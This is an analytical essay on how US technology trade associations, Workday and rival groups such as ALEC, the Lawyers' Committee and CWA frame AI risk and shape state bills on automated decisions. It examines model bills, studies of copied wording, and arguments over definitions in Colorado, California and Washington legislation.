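# How technology trade associations frame AI risk for state legislatures

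## The associations, the bills and the documents

Technology companies fund trade associations to represent them to lawmakers. In the United States, these associations now do much of this work in state capitals. Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), and the states have gone ahead without one. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills in 42 states in a single year that could affect how companies build or use AI. About 9 per cent of them became law.

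An association that wants to stop or reshape one of these bills sends letters, submits testimony, proposes amendments and sometimes circulates a draft law of its own. These documents describe what could go wrong with AI, who or what would be to blame, and what the state should do about it. Communication scholars call giving such an account framing. Many state legislators serve part-time with few staff, so an outside account of a technical subject can influence them considerably. To judge a frame, one needs to know who is speaking, which bill is at issue and how far it has advanced.

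### Who speaks for whom

Six associations recur in the record of state AI bills, and TechNet has the widest membership. TechNet's *Our Story* describes it as a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives". Their companies work in software, AI, online retail, gig work, energy, transport and finance. TechNet has ten offices, seven of them in state capitals, and offers its members lobbying in all fifty states. Executives of Google, Amazon, Intuit, Etsy and Nasdaq sit on its council. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, as new members. TechNet therefore represents both companies that build those models and companies that might only buy software to sort job applications.

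The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice are closer to the consumer internet, and Google, Meta and Amazon have belonged to both. CCIA, the older of the two, has represented communications and technology firms for more than fifty years, according to its *State Legislation*. Airbnb joined its European arm in March (CCIA, 2026). NetChoice began as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce, and its *About Us* gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". NetChoice also sues states, and its staff remind legislators of this when they testify, so a NetChoice letter about a bill can also serve as a warning of a lawsuit.

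The companies in the *Board of Directors* of BSA, formerly the Business Software Alliance, mostly sell software to other businesses, including Microsoft, Salesforce, IBM, SAP, Oracle, ServiceNow and Workday. Google, Amazon and Meta have no seat. Such a firm rarely makes decisions about job applicants or tenants itself, but its customers use its product to make them. In the bills, the firm is a developer (the company that builds a system) and its customer is a deployer (the business or agency that uses the system on people), so BSA's members have a strong interest in where a law draws the line between the two. BSA also runs programmes that enforce its members' software licences, a benefit unrelated to AI.

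The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) overlaps with BSA but reaches further into data and publishing. It has more than 700 members, including analytics firms, information services and digital publishers, according to FISD, its financial data arm. SIIA says members can "help direct" the policy agenda.

Adam Kovacevich, who had led Google's policy and external affairs team, launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021 as a centre-left coalition, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, states that corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it does not speak for individual partner companies. This makes it a borderline case of a trade association, but it can be counted as one because its staff introduce it as "a tech industry association" when they write to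 legislators.

Companies pay for all this, mostly through dues, but how much each one pays seldom becomes public. Tax-exempt bodies must let anyone inspect their annual returns, as BSA's accountants noted when they sent it the 2023 return, but the public copy need not name the payers. *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), a critical account by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large platforms, reports that Amazon gave TechNet at least $10,000 in 2022 and helped found Chamber of Progress along with Facebook, Google and others. The $10,000 is a minimum, so it doesn't show how much Amazon actually gave.

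Other bodies besides the six associations lobby on the same bills. Workday, a company that sells personnel software, lobbies under its own name, though its chief legal officer is also BSA's secretary. Chambers of commerce represent business in general. The US Chamber of Commerce represents more than three million firms, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Most of those firms will meet AI as buyers and users. State legislators and companies both belong to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where they write template laws together. NetChoice has been one of ALEC's private members and lists an ALEC award in its own history.

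The same company can therefore be represented several times on one side of a dispute, so a letter can have fewer independent opinions behind it than names on it. A list of supporters that the Senate Commerce Committee published for a federal measure includes Google and Meta, along with TechNet, NetChoice, SIIA, the US Chamber and nearly 200 state and local chambers.

### How a bill moves, and what arrives when

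A legislator introduces the bill. A committee hears witnesses, may amend the text, and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. If the chamber passes it, the second chamber repeats these steps, and the governor then signs or vetoes the result. The time this takes varies widely. Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions, was introduced on 1 May 2026 and signed on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its first committee hearing came on the fifth day. Anyone who first spoke up at that hearing was probably late, since lawmakers had been trying to revise the state's earlier AI law for two years and must have settled much of the text before introducing it.

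California's AB 1018, on the same subject, has moved more slowly. The Assembly passed it by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it that summer, according to California Senate Office of Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). The analysis lists its sponsors, which in California are the groups that brought the idea to the bill's author, as the Service Employees International Union California and TechEquity Action. In September the author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, postponed the bill to the following year to allow more talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. On 30 August 2026 it was one vote from passing the Senate. California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) has no entry for it on the session's final day.

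Different documents appear at different stages of this process. The model bill, a template for lawmakers in several states to adapt, comes first, before anyone has introduced a bill. ALEC, companies and associations all write these templates, and civil society groups have disputed some of them, including Workday's.

Associations write testimony for committee hearings. A typical example is the testimony NetChoice (2026) sent to Connecticut's Joint Committee on General Law on 3 March against SB 5, a wide-ranging AI bill. Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, first described NetChoice's members and praised part of the bill. He then asked the committee to oppose the rest "in its current form" and gave three reasons. He closed by proposing, as a fallback, that legislators pass the workforce training on its own and wait for Congress on everything else. Under the signature, NetChoice notes that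 its views are not necessarily those of all its members.

An amendment request is narrower. It proposes new wording for particular lines and often goes straight to the bill's author, so it leaves little public record. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) attaches the amendments to the committee record for 5 May 2026, but their text does not show who asked for them. Coalition letters are more public by design. Many organisations sign one text, usually shortly before a floor vote, partly to show how many of them share its position. The last kind of document is the veto request, which goes to the governor alone once both chambers have passed a bill. The window is short. Colorado's governor had 30 days after the 2026 session to sign or veto the bills on his desk, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

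Trade associations can keep pressing for changes after a bill is signed. Colorado's attorney general has to write rules to carry out SB 26-189, and in October 2026 Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. Crenshaw also asked for a narrower test for when software counts as influencing a decision. Associations can use rulemaking to raise definitions they failed to change in the legislature, before a smaller audience.

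### Two families of bill

Most of the bills fall into two groups, which treat risk differently. The first covers automated decision systems, meaning software whose scores, rankings or recommendations people use to make decisions about others. These bills apply to "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. The risk is that a person is refused unfairly or by mistake and may never be able to explain why. Many people could already be facing such refusals.

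The second group of bills covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, and the Connecticut bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The bills address the risk of a catastrophe with mass casualties or enormous damage, which has not happened. Their duties fall on a handful of developers, several of which belong to TechNet.

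Automated decision and "high-risk" bills made up about 11 per cent of those that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, and frontier bills about 3 per cent. No state enacted a new stand-alone automated decision or "high-risk" law that year. In December 2026, the main bills of both kinds, and two that fit neither neatly, stood as follows.

| Bill | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Automated decisions | Became law in 2024; legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
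| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Automated decisions | Governor signed it on 14 May 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | Automated decisions | Passed the Assembly; lapsed in the Senate, August 2024 |
| California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Automated decisions | Passed the Assembly; lapsed without a final Senate vote, 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Automated decisions | Governor vetoed it, March 2025 |
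| California SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier models | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier models | Governor signed it, September 2025; in force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier models | Governor signed it, December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier models | Governor signed it, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Both families, and chatbots | Law; first duties began 1 October 2026 |
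| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Prohibited uses, mainly by government | Law; in force since 1 January 2026 |

Two of these entries could mislead. CalMatters' tracker page for *AB 1018* still listed the California bill as "In Progress" on 1 December, but the two-year session has closed (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*), and a new legislature would have to start again. In Colorado, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI over the 2024 law could delay its replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026, *A view from DC*) still gave 1 January as the replacement's start date. California's privacy regulator will introduce its own rules on automated decisions the same day, so companies in California will face some duties of the kind AB 1018 proposed even though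 the bill failed.

### Reading a letter for its frame

Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave the best-known definition of framing in a 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. To frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them stand out in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A sentence may do several of these things or none, and a text need not include all four. Entman considers what a writer leaves out as important as what goes in. Framing in this sense is not necessarily dishonest. Civil rights groups and safety researchers also frame, and a frame can be accurate.

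In a short letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed Colorado's SB 24-205, a bill meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about such things as work and housing. Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state and local policy for the central region, wrote the letter on 15 April 2024 to Senator Julie Gonzales, who chaired the Colorado Senate's Judiciary Committee.

Marshall opens the letter by calling the sponsor "justly concerned" with discrimination in health, employment and housing, and acknowledging that marginalised communities have suffered it repeatedly. By the last page, the harm under discussion is the bill's effect on business. Marshall argues that the bill "stifles competition" and "stifles innovation" because it would make companies disclose information about their systems and the data behind them. The victims are now smaller platforms, which will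 hesitate to try new things, and consumers, who will lose out as a result.

Marshall argued that no one can reliably find the cause of discrimination, since the bias may lie in the training data, in the person who approves the software's output, or in "any number of other sources", but attributed the loss of innovation to the bill alone. Someone who accepts both claims will be reluctant to place a duty on any particular company and quite ready to blame the legislature. The evidence for the claim about discrimination is weaker than it looks. Marshall's footnote quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who wrote in 2019 that biases "can be created within AI systems" and then grow as the algorithms evolve. That places at least some of the bias inside the product, where its maker has the best chance of finding it. Marshall offered no figure for the lost innovation and no example of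 a firm that such disclosure had deterred.

In the letter, Marshall briefly states that discrimination is wrong and that technology companies oppose it too. Marshall's only example of their good faith is Google's Responsible AI Practices. The letter does not mention that a former Google policy chief founded the organisation on whose behalf Marshall wrote.

Marshall proposed rejecting the bill and strengthening Colorado's existing civil rights law to cover discrimination "online and offline." This is the best part of the argument, because a rule against discrimination that depends on whether a person or a program made the decision would be odd and could push companies towards whichever method the law treats more gently. But Marshall named no section of the code to change and attached no wording, so the committee had only an intention to weigh against the bill. The remedy also shares a problem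 that Marshall had raised. If nobody can say where a biased outcome came from, a rejected tenant will have trouble suing under civil rights law too, and more trouble without the disclosures that the letter opposed.

Marshall's letter does not discuss two other duties in SB 24-205, which required companies to assess their systems for risk and to tell people when such a system was helping to make decisions about them. The only provision Marshall expressed thanks for was a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet certain conditions from liability.

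## Model bills and shared wording

When Chamber of Progress wrote to Colorado's Senate Judiciary Committee, the committee already had the bill, so the group could only ask senators to amend or reject it. A group that supplies a model bill can shape the text before a legislator files it. ALEC's model bill, for example, has brackets for a state's committee names and deadlines. The legislator fills these in, changes anything he or she dislikes and files the bill. By the first hearing, the text already sets out which systems it covers, which decisions count and what each company must do, and anyone who wants to change those terms has to win an amendment.

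Legislators use shared wording to save drafting time and because companies that sell in many states would rather learn one set of terms. But the definitions, which determine much of what a bill will do, can be chosen before any public record exists.

### Workday's draft

The best-documented template came from a company, Workday, rather than a trade association. More than half of the Fortune 500 use its software, some of which helps employers choose among job applicants. In March 2024, The Record's investigation *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a Workday draft that was marked "confidential" but had apparently reached many lawmakers and their aides.

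Its central parts closely resembled bills that legislators had introduced in six states in early 2024: New York and Washington on 8 January, Connecticut and Rhode Island on 7 February, Illinois on 8 February and California on 15 February. All six contained a line, with slight changes, that limited the bill to tools built, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Critics called this limit a loophole. Companies would assess their own systems, with no independent audit, and workers would get no right to sue.

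Workday campaigned openly, though it kept its draft confidential. Chandler Morse, its vice president for corporate affairs, told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that the company was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals, and he urged them to agree on a common model. Maryland introduced no bill, but Washington, California and Connecticut did. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored Washington's bill, said he had worked on it with Workday and several other technology companies, and had also talked to a legislator in California. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for her bill, AB 2930, quoted Morse as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft, and The Record found that key language in his bill matched the draft almost word for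 word.

Workday replied that it had been "helping lay the groundwork for AI regulation since 2019". Its spokesperson argued that the law should distinguish decisions that software controls from those in which an informed person uses the software's output and answers for the result. The spokesperson called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and said that in California the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. The company also said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island.

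The reply is partly convincing. Workday was asking for a law that would put duties on products like its own, which many companies in the field were not. But it was also being sued by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, who said its software had helped turn him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday called the suit meritless. A company facing such a suit has good reason to care which tools a discrimination law covers and who may bring a case under it.

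### The legislators' own network

Workday's method had a precedent in privacy law. According to The Record, Amazon had helped write data privacy legislation that became a model for several states. Maroney was the lead sponsor of the version that Connecticut passed, and other states later copied it, partly because he promoted it in a multistate working group of legislators. Bracy's *US state AI legislation in 2025* notes that Connecticut was the fifth state with a comprehensive privacy law. Maroney then began using the same network to work on AI, and on 1 March 2024 a second Workday executive presented the company's ideas to it.

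By October 2024 the group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which organised its meetings. The forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* sets out the group's rules. A bipartisan steering committee chaired by Maroney chose the topics and speakers. Some sessions were open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff. All followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could not reveal who had said what. The group did not promote a model bill of its own, but its members were free to publish one.

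Sixty-two legislators from 32 states, including Bauer-Kahan and Shavers, signed *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter that IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published in December 2024. They promised draft model bills by early January. That month, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) counted 11 bills in seven states with the same core requirements. Deployers would have to take "reasonable care" against bias, write impact assessments, and tell people when a system was a "substantial factor" in a decision about them. These requirements came from Maroney's 2024 bill, which had failed under a veto threat, and from Colorado's SB 24-205, which began as a version of that bill. MLex, a regulatory news service, counted such bills in 20 or more states besides Colorado that year, and reported that many stalled after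 technology companies opposed them.

A shared draft lets a trade association seek a change to a definition once for many states. On 27 January 2025 the group heard testimony on an updated Connecticut bill, a Texas bill and a framework for legislators elsewhere. Speaking for SIIA, Abbate (2025) called the framework "a thoughtful approach" but asked for narrower terms. She wanted "algorithmic discrimination" to cover only "measurable, demonstrable harm", "substantial factor" to be tighter, and "consequential decision" to cover less of what schools do. She also wanted deployers, not developers, to be responsible for notifying consumers. She asked every state to use the same terms, and objected that Texas had added a "distributor" to the usual developer and deployer. Uniform terms help companies comply and could help consumers who move between states, but they also spread any narrowing to every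 state that adopts them.

Most of the witnesses invited that day came from industry and "offered ways to weaken the policies", according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025). "Weaken" is an opponent's word for what Abbate called refinement. Legislators also heard opposing testimony from the federation itself, Consumer Reports, the labour federation AFL-CIO and two digital rights groups.

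Within weeks the group was under attack from the right. Critics of state AI laws accused the Future of Privacy Forum of importing European regulation. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied this, pointed out that over 90 per cent of its funding came from the private sector, and withdrew the forum from the group on 25 February. In April Senator Ted Cruz, writing as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), complained that steering committee members had introduced bills reflecting the forum's priorities, such as disparate impact (when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group of people).

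In a little over a year, critics criticized the same network as a channel for Workday and as a channel for civil rights regulation. Both charges are hard to test because the sessions were closed. The legislators continued without the forum. In May 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), members were preparing a letter against a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. One member, Virginia delegate Michelle Maldonado, thought the ban looked like a concerted industry effort to stop the states.

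### A checklist instead of a draft

BSA seems never to have published its own model bill, but it has taken much the same list of principles from state to state. BSA's *AI Snapshot* (2023), a set of slides for the National Conference of State Legislatures, has headings on the distinct roles of developers and deployers, risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk AI. BSA (2024) showed Colorado's AI task force slides with nearly identical headings. In March 2024 BSA advised Texas to concentrate on high-risk uses. In September 2025 it sent Massachusetts a list of what it would "strongly recommend", beginning with the uses that affect consumers most. BSA's 2026 testimony to Maryland introduced its list with the same sentence but put a new item first, that companies should answer for risks "within their control". In *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns*, BSA likewise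 objected that Colorado's SB 26-189 would hold developers responsible for decisions beyond their control.

BSA wanted states to adopt these principles. In October 2024 it said it would press them towards "a consistent and harmonized approach" (Baksh, 2024, *BSA Aims To Steer “Wave” of State AI Legislation Toward Risk-Based Approach*). It had already praised two bills that contained the principles, SB 24-205 and Maroney's bill, for focusing on high-risk uses and relying on impact assessments (BSA, 2024, *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement*). Workday's draft also relied on impact assessments. A checklist can therefore shape a bill even if the bill uses none of its wording.

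NetChoice has also backed ready-made bills, though on a different subject. In a one-page handout, NetChoice (2026) recommended two "good policy examples", one on AI-generated sexual images of children and one on intimate deepfakes of adults. Both have the same titles as ALEC model bills. This is unsurprising because NetChoice has been an ALEC member, but the titles alone don't show who drafted the text. The handout attributes the risk to "the bad actors who abuse digital tools", so its remedy is to punish the person who makes or spreads the image. That works reasonably well for deepfakes, but it doesn't help a tenant whom a landlord's software has wrongly scored, because that can happen without anyone meaning harm.

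### Three rival templates

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, finalised in August 2024, opens with findings on human flourishing and economic growth, and a finding that governments have met past technologies with "panicked and misguided responses". It would set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the attorney general. The office's first task would be to find regulatory barriers to AI. It would also look for gaps in the law, but only where existing law fails to deal with "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable harm". The word "non-speculative" excludes many harms, perhaps including any catastrophe that has not yet happened.

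The act would create an office to oversee AI policy but puts few duties on companies. A firm may apply to join a "learning laboratory", where the office studies particular uses of AI, and may ask for temporary relief such as lower fines or extra time to fix a violation. In return it must limit its testing, report to the office and immediately disclose any incident that harms consumers. Firms that do not join have no new duties. The act encourages but does not require state agencies to list the AI they use and record whether anyone has checked it for bias. It does not define artificial intelligence, which one of its findings describes as having "no consensus definition".

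*State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) presents seven model policies from an ALEC task force. One of them, the Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act, would confirm that discrimination the law already forbids stays illegal whatever tool a company uses. Marshall asked Colorado for something similar in 2024 but offered no wording. ALEC's act supplies the wording but still does not require disclosures to rejected applicants.

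The *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law addressed to Congress, frames AI risk from the rejected applicant's point of view. The committee argues that systems trained on data from generations of segregation repeat its results in tenant screening, hiring and credit. The bill would ban algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Before releasing a system, a company would have to check whether harm was plausible and, if so, hire an independent auditor to examine the system's design and possible effects. Deployers would then reassess the system every year, send the results to the Federal Trade Commission and publish a summary.

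The template covers much more than discrimination. Systems would have to be "safe and effective", with "effective" meaning that they work as the company advertises. Developers would need express consent before training on a person's data. In some circumstances people could demand an explanation, appeal a decision or choose a human alternative, and they could sue over violations. Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which closely followed the template, in September 2024 and reintroduced it in December 2025. Damon Hewitt, the Lawyers' Committee's president, joined him at the press conference, according to GBH's *‘Unacceptable’: Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025).

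The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, has issued a third text, *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*. It lists criteria and examples, and refers legislators to other labour groups for draft wording. The risks it names are harmful surveillance of workers and the use of software to manage them. Employers would have to say which systems they use and why, test them for bias and collect only the data they need. Workers could ask for a human to review any decision. Unlike the other templates, it would also let unions evaluate the systems themselves and bar employers from using the systems to identify or penalise organisers.

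CWA also warns against "Workday Bills", which it says legislators have introduced in at least 11 states, a count it took from a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Colorado is one of the 11, yet CWA also gives Colorado's SB 24-205 as an example of good legislation. If both entries refer to the same bill, the union has both praised and condemned it. Even if they don't, the label covers bills that differ a great deal.

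### Counting the copies

The count of 11 came with no stated method. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tried to measure copying directly in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Software split each bill into sentences and compared those of ten words or more with the sentences of three templates. It scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 per cent or more.

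| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where the similar bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The 25 matches cover at most about 1.4 per cent of the sample, and less if any bill matched two templates. The Lawyers' Committee has the most matches, with 12, but five of them were in Congress. In state legislatures, Workday has nine matches and the Lawyers' Committee has seven.

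The study largely confirmed The Record's reporting on Workday, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold and Oklahoma's HB 3835, which the reporter had not listed, exceeded it. There should therefore be six Workday-like bills for 2024, but the chart shows five. Perhaps one of them, such as New York's, is counted under 2023, since New York carries bills over from one year to the next.

The difference over Connecticut is more instructive. Pham and colleagues read only the latest version of each bill, whereas The Record compared Maroney's bill with the draft while he was still revising it. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around certain keywords. Either step could have made them miss Workday's sentences. Colorado's legislators modelled SB 24-205 on the Connecticut bill, and legislators in many states then followed Colorado, so Workday's draft may be an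 indirect source of dozens of bills that no longer share ten sentences with it. It may also not be, because impact assessments and separate duties for developers and deployers were in circulation before 2024, and comparing texts cannot show whose idea they were.

The direction of copying is just as uncertain. Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee's template, which appeared only that December. Its drafters say they borrowed from earlier bills, including California's AB 331, the forerunner of the bill Workday helped develop. ALEC's two matches in 2024 are also uncertain, because Utah passed a law with an AI policy office and a learning laboratory that spring, before ALEC finalised its act. Pham and colleagues note that the 2023 bills may have shaped Workday's template, or that Workday may already have been sharing it privately.

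Matching wording also doesn't show who persuaded whom. Illinois had three Workday-like bills, more than any other state, yet Workday says it never lobbied on AI there. Legislators may have copied one another. Testimony and admissions, such as Maroney's account of receiving the draft and Bauer-Kahan's press release, are better evidence of persuasion.

Workday-like bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The study suggests that press coverage and campaigning against the template may have contributed. The 2025 figure covers only part of the year, but that explains little of the drop, since the Lawyers' Committee's count rose over the same months. Legislators could also copy a newer text by then, from Maroney's group. It was probably the most widely copied AI bill of 2025, and it was not one of the three templates that Pham and colleagues tested.

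The ACLU also has a stake in the result. It endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, which, according to the study, follows the Lawyers' Committee's template almost sentence by sentence but omits its title on data security. One of the ACLU's lawyers, Cody Venzke, had criticised Workday's draft in The Record because it gave workers no right to sue. This is unlikely to have skewed the counts much, because the study gives its keywords and thresholds and anyone can rerun the comparison. The ACLU's position could have had more influence on which templates the study traced and on its explanation for Workday's decline, which credits the campaigners.

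## Which systems and decisions count as high-risk

Bills that followed Workday's template covered a hiring tool only if it was the "controlling factor" in a decision. Every bill on automated decisions has some limit of this kind. A company whose product falls outside a bill's definitions would have no duties under it, so trade associations put a good deal of effort into the definitions.

The scope of a bill on high-risk AI depends on which decisions it covers and how much an AI system must contribute to them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addresses both. Under the bill, a decision is "consequential" if it has a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI system is "high-risk"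 if it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one.

"High-risk" in this sense describes what a system is used for, not how often it goes wrong. A program that scores job applicants is high-risk however well it is tested, while a faulty program that sorts a company's photographs is not. This definition is practical because an official can find out what a tool does more easily than how often it errs. But it also lets a bill label tools high-risk when they have never hurt anyone, and trade associations object to this in almost every letter.

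### The argument that the words catch harmless tools

Trade associations raise much the same objection each time to a bill's definition of high-risk. They argue that the wording is broad enough to cover harmless everyday tools, and that companies would have to assess these tools or send notices about them, which would lead some to stop using them. They therefore ask the legislature to narrow the definition.

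Each step of the argument can fail separately. A broad definition does little harm if another clause excludes harmless tools. If the bill still covers a harmless tool, the legislature could exempt it without changing the definition. Narrowing the definition may also exclude harmful uses, so a complete argument would weigh those against the harmless ones, which the letters seldom do.

BSA's main example against California's AB 1018 was a doctor's office that uses scheduling software. In StateScoop's *Big Tech group calls for California high-risk AI bill to narrow its scope*, Craig Albright, a senior vice president at BSA, said that under the bill this "could be considered affecting the accessibility of the health care business". He wanted the bill to cover only systems meant to decide whether someone is eligible. BSA also publicised a newspaper report in which he used the same example.

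The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) sets out the text that Albright was criticising. The text defined a consequential decision as one that "materially impacts the cost, terms, quality, or accessibility" of any of 16 listed things, including health care. Albright was right about the word "accessibility", because a patient without an appointment has no access to the doctor. But the software also had to be an "automated decision system", which meant that it came from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, issued a simplified output such as a score or recommendation, assisted or replaced a person's discretionary judgement, and materially affected people.

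"Scheduling software" can mean a calendar that shows a receptionist the free slots, which fails this test, or a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments and double-books them, which passes it. A patient whom the second program wrongly marks as unreliable may wait longer for care. Scheduling software is a persuasive example mostly because listeners will think of the calendar.

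Albright also objected to the bill's phrase about tools that "assist" human decisions. According to the committee's analysis, California law already used the words "assist or replace" for an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies. So officials could work with the phrase, but in the inventory it only determined what an agency had to list. In AB 1018 it would have triggered performance evaluations and outside audits, so its vagueness would have mattered more.

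A better example came from a public agency with no software to sell. *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*, a California Legislature bill analysis, reports the State Water Board's view that the definition was vague enough to cover Excel workbooks. Staff across the board's programmes used these workbooks, and many informed actions that the bill might treat as consequential. The board expected the cost to be probably in the millions of dollars a year. It had an interest in the outcome because it would have had to comply with the bill, but its reading was plausible. The exclusions in the 2025 text named calculators and databases but not spreadsheets, and a workbook can contain a statistical model.

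The legislature responded by excluding spreadsheets from AB 1018, as the bill's text of 28 August 2026 shows. The exclusion did not remove any decisions about people from the bill.

### How AB 1018 narrowed and BSA's objection changed

BSA supported impact assessments for high-risk uses in California, as in other states, but it objected to the definitions in AB 1018. When Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025, BSA (2025) criticized its "overly broad scope", and that August BSA (2025) asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to define the key terms clearly.

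In September the Senate removed generative AI systems from the bill and added several exemptions, according to the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems* (2025). The later text also includes a "profiling" requirement, which limits the bill to software that takes in someone's personal information and produces a score, classification or recommendation to evaluate that person or predict something about them. In BSA's *AB 1018 Amendments Don't Resolve Concerns* (2025), Albright said that profiling "does little to narrow that scope". But it narrows the scope considerably in his own example. The bill would not cover a program that matches patients to free slots without evaluating them, though it would still cover one that predicts missed appointments.

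On 25 August 2026, after a further round of amendments, BSA (2026) still objected that the bill would regulate "statistical analysis and data modeling used in assisting human decision-making". Unlike the complaint about the clinic, this one concerns the technique rather than the decision. It is accurate, since the bill still named statistical modelling and data analytics. But the technique is a poor guide to the harm, because a landlord can reject a tenant just as finally with a five-variable formula as with a large neural network. A bill limited to sophisticated AI would give landlords a reason to prefer the formula.

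Three days after that statement, the Senate amended the definition of a consequential decision again. It replaced "cost, terms, quality, or accessibility" with a person's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for" a listed good. Colorado had enacted nearly the same phrase in May. The amendment removed both words that Albright had singled out, "quality" and "accessibility", although "access to" covers some of the same meaning.

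On 24 August, the Orange County Business Council (OCBC), a regional business group, explained its continued opposition in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). It acknowledged that the amendments "substantially narrow" the bill. Among them it listed special provisions for some organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, that might have helped Albright's clinic. It stayed opposed because the bill would still create a new set of state rules and new liability. No definition could have met that objection, so when a group complains of broad scope, it is worth checking whether it would accept a narrower bill.

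### Vague is not the same as broad

In January 2026, CCIA argued twice that AI bills in Washington State would cover too much. On HB 2157, CCIA (2026) warned that loosely defined terms such as "substantial factor" and "meaningful consideration" could capture "routine, low-risk uses of AI", but it gave no example of such a use. Thirteen days later, CCIA (2026) sent senators a letter on a similar bill, SB 6284, with the example of a recruiter who uses AI to sort résumés while people handle the rest of the hiring. Aodhan Downey, CCIA's policy manager for the western states, wrote that "the bill is unclear" on whether the AI would be a "substantial factor" in that case.

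Downey described Colorado's 2024 law as mirroring the Washington bill. Under Colorado's definition, a factor is substantial if an AI system generates it, it helps in making the decision, and it can change the outcome. Sorting résumés will normally meet all three conditions, because the order affects which ones the recruiter reads. The Washington bill may have been harder to apply, since Downey also quoted the terms "principal basis" and "meaningful consideration", which are not in Colorado's definition, and said the bill left "meaningful consideration" undefined.

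If so, Washington's drafters should have defined it. But the letter objects both that nobody can tell whether the recruiter's tool counts and that the definition could capture any AI output that helps with a decision. These objections conflict, because if any such output counts, the recruiter's tool plainly does. Clearer wording would fix the vagueness, but the legislature would have to narrow the definition to fix its breadth. Résumé sorting is also a strange example of a harmless tool, because it can end someone's application.

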